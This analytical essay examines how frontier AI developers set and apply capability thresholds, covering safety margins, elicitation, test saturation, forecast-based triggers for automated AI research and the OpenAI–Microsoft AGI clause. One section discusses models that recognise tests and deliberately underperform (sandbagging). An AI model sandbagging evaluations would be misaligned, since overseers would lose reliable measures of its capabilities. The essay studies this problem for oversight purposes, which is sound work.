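A safety margin is a warning level set below the real threshold, so that the duty begins before a model reaches that threshold. Suppose a 10% success rate is what worries the company. A rule requiring ten successes in 100 attempts would catch a model exactly at that rate only 55% of the time. Lowering the requirement to five successes raises this to 98%, but a model with a success rate of only 3% then sets off the warning in 18% of tests, where before it almost never did. With only ten attempts, the company can't set the requirement below one success, so it has to run more attempts or use an easier task. If the model succeeds 30% of the time on an easier version, a rule requiring one success in ten attempts catches it 97% of the time.

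The required success rate can change the result just as much. METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the horizon was about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. A threshold of "tasks that take an expert a working day" would therefore cover this model at 50% reliability but not at 80%. The lower reliability is probably the right one for some kinds of harm, since a hacker can tolerate failing half the time, though someone handling a dangerous pathogen may not be able to.

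A safety margin must also be large enough to cover a model's growth before the next test. Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute. Suppose a test triggers a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the real threshold. A model just below the warning level might grow fourfold before the next test, which would take it to about two thirds of the threshold and still leave the company time to act. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

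Experience since then suggests that this was a fair description of the problem, but a margin is no less necessary. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking exercises as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. With a warning level of 50%, OpenAI's best model would have gone from 23 points below it to 26 points above it in three months. The EU Code requires signatories to include a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, but doesn't specify its size.

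### Gains from elicitation, tools and spending

A test score reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had an open-weight coding model attempt a standard set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per fault, and the same model fixed at least 56% with 250 attempts. Repeated attempts help most where a program can check which one succeeded, as in much of coding and hacking. They would help less with advice on laboratory work, where each check may take weeks.

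Prompting and tools can also greatly change a score. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024 that their models solved 29% of a set of beginner hacking exercises. By the end of that year, the nonprofit Palisade Research had reached 95% on the same set with ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Palisade used different models, so not all of the difference comes from elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) measures such improvements by the extra training compute that would give the same gain. Most of the techniques it surveys were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some were worth more than twentyfold, which a sixfold buffer would not cover.

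Developers therefore try to test a model as a capable attacker would use it. OpenAI uses the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, it regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to assume that someone might steal the weights or get past the safeguards, and to consider the further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources for.

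These are good rules, but companies can fail to follow them without meaning to. In a log of its policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests under the original policy lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this probably hadn't hidden much ability. But in the table above, if a weak prompt cuts a model's success rate from 20% to 10%, its chance of meeting the ten-in-100 rule falls from almost certain to about half.

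### Ruling in and ruling out

One clear success at a realistic task can be strong evidence that a model has a capability, but no number of failures can completely rule the capability out. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, a tester needs about 300 failures and no successes. Even then, the result applies only to that task and that way of prompting the model.

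A policy must say what happens when a company can show neither that a capability is present nor that it is absent. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, with evidence on the threat models, the tests, the elicitation and the improvement it expected before the next round of testing. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might spend a substantial period unable to rule out the risk from models that it also could not show were close to the threshold.

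On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having decided whether the model needed them. These protections include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. According to Anthropic's report on the decision, Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests, so the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level up, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, needed ASL-3. Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

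OpenAI reached a similar position, although its framework does not require it to treat an uncertain case as a crossing. Under that framework, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology and chemistry, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, it rated GPT-5's reasoning model High on the same precautionary basis. By December, Axios reported, OpenAI was planning and testing as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

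In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and later raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. At the Critical level, the difference between "has" and "may have" can decide whether development stops. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If a model only appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start work on safeguards. In August, OpenAI took a middle course by partially pausing Astra, and it also monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. If OpenAI's policy had included Anthropic's 2025 rule, the words "cannot rule out" would have been enough to trigger every duty attached to the Critical level.

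In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Later that month, it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold. It now promises to discuss in regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, which leaves the standard of proof more open. Anthropic also says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which were originally provisional, as the baseline for the lower chemical and biological threshold.

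Requiring companies to rule out a capability has drawbacks. As models improve, more will fall into the uncertain range, and some will get expensive safeguards they don't need. The label also becomes less informative, since "treated as High" covers both models that have the capability and models that a company could not show to lack it. But the alternative is to wait for proof, and the first convincing demonstration of the capability could be an attack. Anthropic also found it useful to start early because it could develop and test its protections before it needed them. Ruling out seems the better standard for safeguards that a company can relax later, but it is harder to defend for a permanent ban.

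### When tests saturate

A test saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. It can then no longer distinguish a model at the threshold from one far beyond it, or rule out the capability in new models, because they all pass. In the precautionary cases above, models were doing well on tests that had once been reassuring, but the tests were too unlike real weapons work to prove the capability.

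A good test can quickly become too easy to measure a capability precisely. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even an expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. The set included 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. With so few hard tasks left, METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A company with a 20-hour threshold could have used that estimate to argue that the model was above or below it.

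METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

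METR could still find tasks that the models did badly. But these tasks need human judges, who are slow and may disagree, and a model's poor judgement about research design is weak evidence of whether it can hack into a bank. A developer that replaces a saturated hacking test with an open-ended one can measure higher levels of ability, but the result is less clear-cut. It therefore depends more on the expert's judgement, just when a finding may start to cost the company a lot.

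### Ways to get the result a developer wants

The simplest way to game a capability test is weak elicitation. A developer can give the model few attempts, poor tools or a short time limit, and truthfully report that it failed. An outsider who doesn't know the full test conditions cannot distinguish that result from an honest test of a weaker model.

A developer can also test an early version. Suppose a model succeeds 3% of the time before its last round of training and 10% afterwards. Under the one-in-ten rule, testing the early version instead of the final one cuts the chance of a trigger event from 65% to 26%. OpenAI reduces this risk by testing the version it plans to deploy. However, it normally requires no additional safety measures for models it fine-tunes or distils from a model below High, unless it has reason to believe capability has risen significantly. This avoids a lot of pointless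 testing, but someone has to suspect a jump in capability before it is measured.

Choosing the test after seeing the results is harder to detect. If a developer runs five separate ten-attempt tests on the model that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one test has no successes is about 88%. A developer that can decide afterwards which test counts can therefore usually report a test with no successes.

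Fixing the tests in advance would prevent this, and OpenAI does so for its indicative thresholds. Anthropic stopped in 2024, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion of that change, one participant objected that employees would now design tests as they went along and that a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models would approve the results. Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive only accepts or rejects a written case that the model is below the threshold. The first point is fair, but the power to accept the case is most of what a company would need to get the result it wanted. A reasonable compromise would be to register the main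 tests in advance, allow later additions, and publish all the results.

The last method is to move the threshold. Anthropic's 2026 policy narrowed its lower weapons threshold to chemical and biological weapons, where the 2025 policy had also covered nuclear and radiological ones. Its higher threshold used to concern help for state weapons programmes of moderate means and now concerns a team's need for rare specialists. Anthropic revised the higher threshold again in May 2026 and said this was to follow the danger more closely. Google may update an alert threshold that a model has already reached if it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. These changes may be improvements, but their timing can look bad. Eight days before it switched ASL-3 on, Anthropic took sophisticated insiders out of the list of thieves that ASL-3 must stop. Its stated reason was that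 the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised how the company's commitments had changed by the launch. Changes would be easier to trust if they applied only to models that the company had not yet tested.

### Models that recognise tests

Even when the tester is honest, a model may perform worse on a test than it could, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" when it makes a safety test unreliable. OpenAI plans either to find elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capability. Anthropic also warns that its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

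The possibility that a model deliberately underperforms mainly makes it harder to show that a capability is absent. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails, it may have held back. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a capability, and its test detects the capability 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a failed test, the company should lower its estimate to about 4%. If a capable model would deliberately fail half the time, the test detects only 45% of capable models, and the estimate after a failed test is about 19%. More attempts don't help if the model holds back on all of them. The tester needs a different kind of evidence, such as how the model performs when further training rewards it for doing the task well.

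### Outside testing and retesting

Developers can reply that they need not rely on a single in-house test. They can repeat tests to catch improvements in elicitation, and they can use outside testers, who have less reason to want a low score. OpenAI says it follows new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. Under the EU Code, signatories update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used capability trends to judge the risk from both the model itself and further development over the following six months, which in effect added a six-month safety margin.

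Outside testers have also gained better access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers its assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some companies now let outside evaluators work inside the company. Such access makes it harder for a developer to show outsiders only an early version of a model or to hide the conditions of a test.

Much outside testing and review still depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it decides that a model needs deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. Anthropic commits in advance to an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past its automated-research threshold. A chemical or biological finding alone does not require one, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some power over the company, can request a review at other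 times. A commentary on Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

An evaluator with access to evidence may also not be free to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers had a second opinion on the company's finding but could not check most of the grounds for it. Retesting may show that an earlier test was wrong only after the model has been released. A company that hosts its model can then add filters or withdraw it, but if it has published the weights, it can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded.

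## Thresholds met by forecast

Retesting can only correct a finding about a model that already exists. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can apply before the relevant model exists, because a forecast of the company's own progress is enough to meet it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold by forecast, one day after releasing a model that it said had not met it.

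### The two conditions

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company meets the threshold if it determines that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Presumably, models that did all the work of a $100 million team would still count if they cost $500 million.

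Anthropic calls the second condition "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, the company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff, compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

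Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year triples training compute and also triples the efficiency of the algorithms, for a ninefold gain in "effective" scale. A doubled rate would therefore be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold. That is 3³, or three years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate.

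Researchers must speed up even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments. If compute stays the same, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for a smaller speed-up in algorithms, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls using emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, but even if 12 were accurate, overall progress might only have doubled.

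### How the threshold changed

It therefore matters whether "double" refers to researchers or to capabilities, and Anthropic did not always specify which it meant. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one part for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and the other for a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. When Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described the acceleration as fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant aggregate capabilities.

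The July version settled the harder question of how to count AI's contribution when progress would otherwise have slowed. If progress without AI's help would have slowed to 0.8 times its best earlier rate, and AI doubles it, progress runs at 1.6 times the best earlier rate. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, even though AI has had a dramatic effect. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is supposed to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and that there may be no such increase if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution. This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic acknowledges in the same changelog that the threshold has been difficult to put into operation. The change also made the threshold harder to meet, and it came a week before the date that Anthropic's next risk assessment would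 cover.

### From the August report to METR's reviews

Anthropic's first assessment of 2026, the February Risk Report covering Claude Opus 4.6, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the company's tests had saturated, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, some of which had appeared after the model's release. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning signs that appear before a change occurs.

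By the time of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the answer was much closer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident about this than before.

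The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year's progress falls about 11 days short of two years of ordinary progress, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right.

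METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. The review considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that date, though most of the researchers leaned towards thinking it had not.

On the same day, METR published its separate assessment of Anthropic's pace in October, based on access to internal data. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice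 as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate from this index as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The table converts some of these figures into yearly gains, using the ninefold baseline in Anthropic's example and assuming that the index rises steadily with effective scale.

| Pace relative to baseline | Gain in one year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
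| 1.4 | 22-fold | METR's estimate with all developers' models included |
| 1.5 | 27-fold | Lower end of METR's interval for Anthropic |
| 1.9 | 65-fold | METR's main benchmark estimate |
| 1.97 | 76-fold | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 2 | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 2.8 | 470-fold | Upper end of METR's interval |

Even this interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it reflects only the error in each model's score. METR's estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the same data. The figure for all developers may be lower, at 1.4, because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted a single large jump with the Mythos models followed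 by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had evidence against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a moderate acceleration is harder to exclude.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR found that the pace of progress had about doubled and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's threshold is a doubling that is plausibly due to automation. It is less clear that Anthropic had "observed" a doubling, because the main benchmark estimate was slightly below two and METR's baseline was not necessarily the fastest period that the policy would allow. But the threshold is also met if Anthropic expects a doubling, and the company would have found it hard to argue that it expected anything less when progress was already near double and AI's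 contribution was growing.

### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filing with US securities regulators went through three versions, the first in October. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it wrote that it had met it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

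The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the second condition concerns the whole company's pace, to which one model only contributes, and an expected doubling is enough to meet it. Suppose Anthropic's pace in November was 1.8 times the baseline and it expected its next models to raise this to 2.2. The system card would be correct, since Mythos 5.2 would not have replaced the research staff or doubled the pace, and so would the filing, since Anthropic expected a doubling. But someone who had read only the system card could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

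### Why a forecast might be the better trigger

A benchmark measures a finished model, so its scores reflect research the company has already done. Suppose automation doubles the pace of research on 1 January, but the first model built on that research takes four months to reach testing. Until May, the scores follow the old trend. If the company then needs six months of scores to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump, it can't determine that the pace has doubled until November. By then it has made 20 months of progress at the old pace in ten months, which is about a 39-fold gain on Anthropic's ninefold baseline, instead of sixfold. If the company had trusted a forecast in January, it could have started on its safeguards ten months earlier.

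Some of those safeguards also take a long time to build. Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks, one possible way to protect its systems, would be feasible within one or two years. The company thinks powerful AI may arrive in that period. If work begins only once the capability exists, a security measure that takes two years to build will be ready two years late.

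Measurement is also getting harder. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires an estimate of how fast the work would go without it. METR had trouble with this in an experiment comparing software developers working with and without AI tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. A clean comparison is even less likely inside an AI company, where nearly everyone uses the tools.

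### Why outsiders have trouble with a forecast

Outsiders can in principle repeat a test, but a company's forecast of its own progress depends on unreleased models, training plans and research results that it has good commercial reasons to hide. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that redacting METR's assessment made it harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even full publication would not have settled the forecast, because the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure how to put it together.

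The word "expect" is also vague, because Anthropic's policy does not specify how far ahead the forecast may look or how likely the doubling must be. Suppose a company sees a 60% chance of a pace of 1.7 and a 40% chance of 2.6. A doubling is then less likely than not, but the average of the forecast is 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 2.06, which is above the threshold. If the company must act unless it can rule out a doubling, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required for other capabilities, it has also crossed the threshold. The private August report similarly gave a central estimate just under two and a plausible chance of exceeding two. Anthropic could honestly say "not yet" in August because it was free to count a doubling as expected only if one was more likely than not.

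Anthropic also has not said what happens if the expected doubling does not occur. A wrong forecast would mean it had taken some unnecessary precautions, which is tolerable, but repeated false alarms would make later determinations less credible.

### What the determination obliges Anthropic to do

The practical consequences are smaller than the name "dramatic acceleration" might suggest. Nothing in the policy makes Anthropic stop training or withhold a model simply because it has met the threshold. For models at this level, the company plans to:

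- run ambitious "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical activity in AI development and have AI search the logs for problems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- make its own search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its public bug-bounty programme;
- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

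Some of this work had begun well before the determination. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched the moonshot projects. It treats its roadmap goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, and says they are not hard commitments.

The policy also recommends a standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither groups backed by leading states nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic declines to promise that it will meet this standard alone, but it promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the other, there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can argue convincingly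 that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. The promise does not cover a close race with a less careful competitor. Both situations are also hard to establish from outside, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

The outside review is the firmest duty, but the forecast makes it unclear when that duty begins. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted text and may publish their disagreements. The duty applies when Anthropic concludes that a particular model "crosses the threshold". But the November determination was about future models and the company's pace, and Anthropic had just reported that Mythos 5.2 did not cross. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review. It may well arrange a review anyway, as METR's work in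 2026 suggests. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one for the August report. It would be simpler for the determination to trigger the review automatically.

### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, shortened to four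 weeks.

This lagging indicator is much more demanding than Anthropic's second condition. The example implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks. Doubling the pace, as Anthropic's condition requires, would cut that to ten, which is still far from Critical. OpenAI would also have to sustain the required speed for months before the indicator applied, and would make several generations of progress in that time. The leading indicator avoids that delay, but it concerns what an agent can do, so a forecast of faster progress is not enough to meet it. But reaching Critical has a stronger effect, because OpenAI must then halt development. A company can more easily accept an early, uncertain trigger if the trigger does not stop its work.

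In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, so the statement does not by itself imply that OpenAI had reached High. But the framework measures a system's effect on OpenAI's researchers, which the job title doesn't describe. An intern that each researcher can copy a hundred times might help more than a single experienced engineer would. OpenAI could therefore truthfully announce the intern without settling whether any duty had begun.

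### Ways to delay or avoid the finding

A company can game a forecast most easily by postponing it. Anthropic itself determines whether its threshold has been met, and its policy sets no deadline for doing so once the evidence is strong. METR thought a crossing plausible on 15 July, 118 days before 10 November. If Anthropic was at double pace throughout that period, its effective scale would have grown about fourfold. This doesn't show that the company delayed deliberately. Most of METR's researchers thought it had probably not crossed in July, and newer unreleased models later strengthened the evidence for a lasting acceleration. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, also limit how long Anthropic can avoid the question. A company about to sell shares has mixed motives, because announcing rapid progress may attract some investors and worry others.

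A company also has discretion in choosing the baseline. Epoch AI found that on several measures, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. If a company counts that faster trend as progress made without much help from AI, it meets the threshold only when the pace doubles again, to four to six times the older rate. If it counts only the older trend, it may have met the threshold when reasoning models arrived, perhaps with little automation involved. Anthropic's requirement of at least three generations prevents it from using a single unusually good release as the baseline. It still has to judge when AI's contributions became "significant", and moving that date by a few months could change whether it meets the threshold.

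A company can also attribute the speed-up to hiring or computing power. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason, and the staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025 and that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the benchmark figure of 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Under a rule that required AI alone to double the pace, Anthropic could have claimed to be below the threshold. Its actual rule requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, which is difficult to deny on these numbers.

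Better public data would make all three methods harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though its own models supplied the ratings. These figures show a trend without revealing much about methods, but they don't measure the acceleration itself. A company could add a fixed baseline and a dated forecast, such as a 60% chance that its progress over the next 12 months will be at least double that baseline. Outsiders still couldn't check the reasoning in advance, but they could judge the company's forecasts if it later published its internal models' scores.

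## Public announcements and contractual declarations

Anthropic met its threshold by telling investors what it expected. A rule could go further and treat a capability as present once an authorized party declares it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, worked roughly this way for several years, and billions of dollars depended on the declaration.

### The AGI clause

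When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The companies' contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This definition leaves open how to count "most". Suppose desk work makes up 40% of jobs but 60% of wages. A system that beat people at all desk work and nothing else would be AGI if one counted wages, but not if one counted jobs.

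Because the definition was so loose, it mattered a great deal who applied it. OpenAI's board only had to declare AGI in good faith for the company to limit Microsoft's access to its future technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Berber Jin reproduced in The Algorithmage's *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025). Microsoft could have sued, but a court would have had to decide whether the board was sincere, not whether it was right. OpenAI executives discussed basing a declaration on a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Some Microsoft executives had objected to the clause in 2019 as arbitrary and unenforceable, but Nadella accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI.

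OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement also included a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test probably governed the "sufficient AGI" described in Jin's report, a higher tier that needed Microsoft's approval and would have let OpenAI sell all its technology through other cloud companies.

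Profit is easier to audit than "economically valuable work", but it reflects a company's business more than its model's capability. A company could earn $100 billion from an ordinary model with a billion users, or nothing from a far more capable one it kept in-house. The test also concerned the ability to generate profits, so applying it would have required a forecast. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

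In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one impressive model. The table compares the October terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, with those Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026.

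| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
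| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. Suppose it owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year. If the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030, OpenAI would save $30 billion. The panel was a sensible check on that incentive. It could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, which was enough for a contract in which OpenAI gained by declaring. If a safety law used the same procedure, a company could avoid its duties by never declaring anything, so the panel would need the power to open a case itself.

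In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for establishing whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later, they agreed that the revenue share would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. The public terms now depend on dates and a sum of money, which both companies can check without agreeing on what AGI is. This solution is harder to use in a safety rule, because nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive.

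### A gold medal from an unreleased model

Most capability announcements do not involve a contract. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. OpenAI said the model had worked under exam conditions, without tools or internet access, and that the company would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

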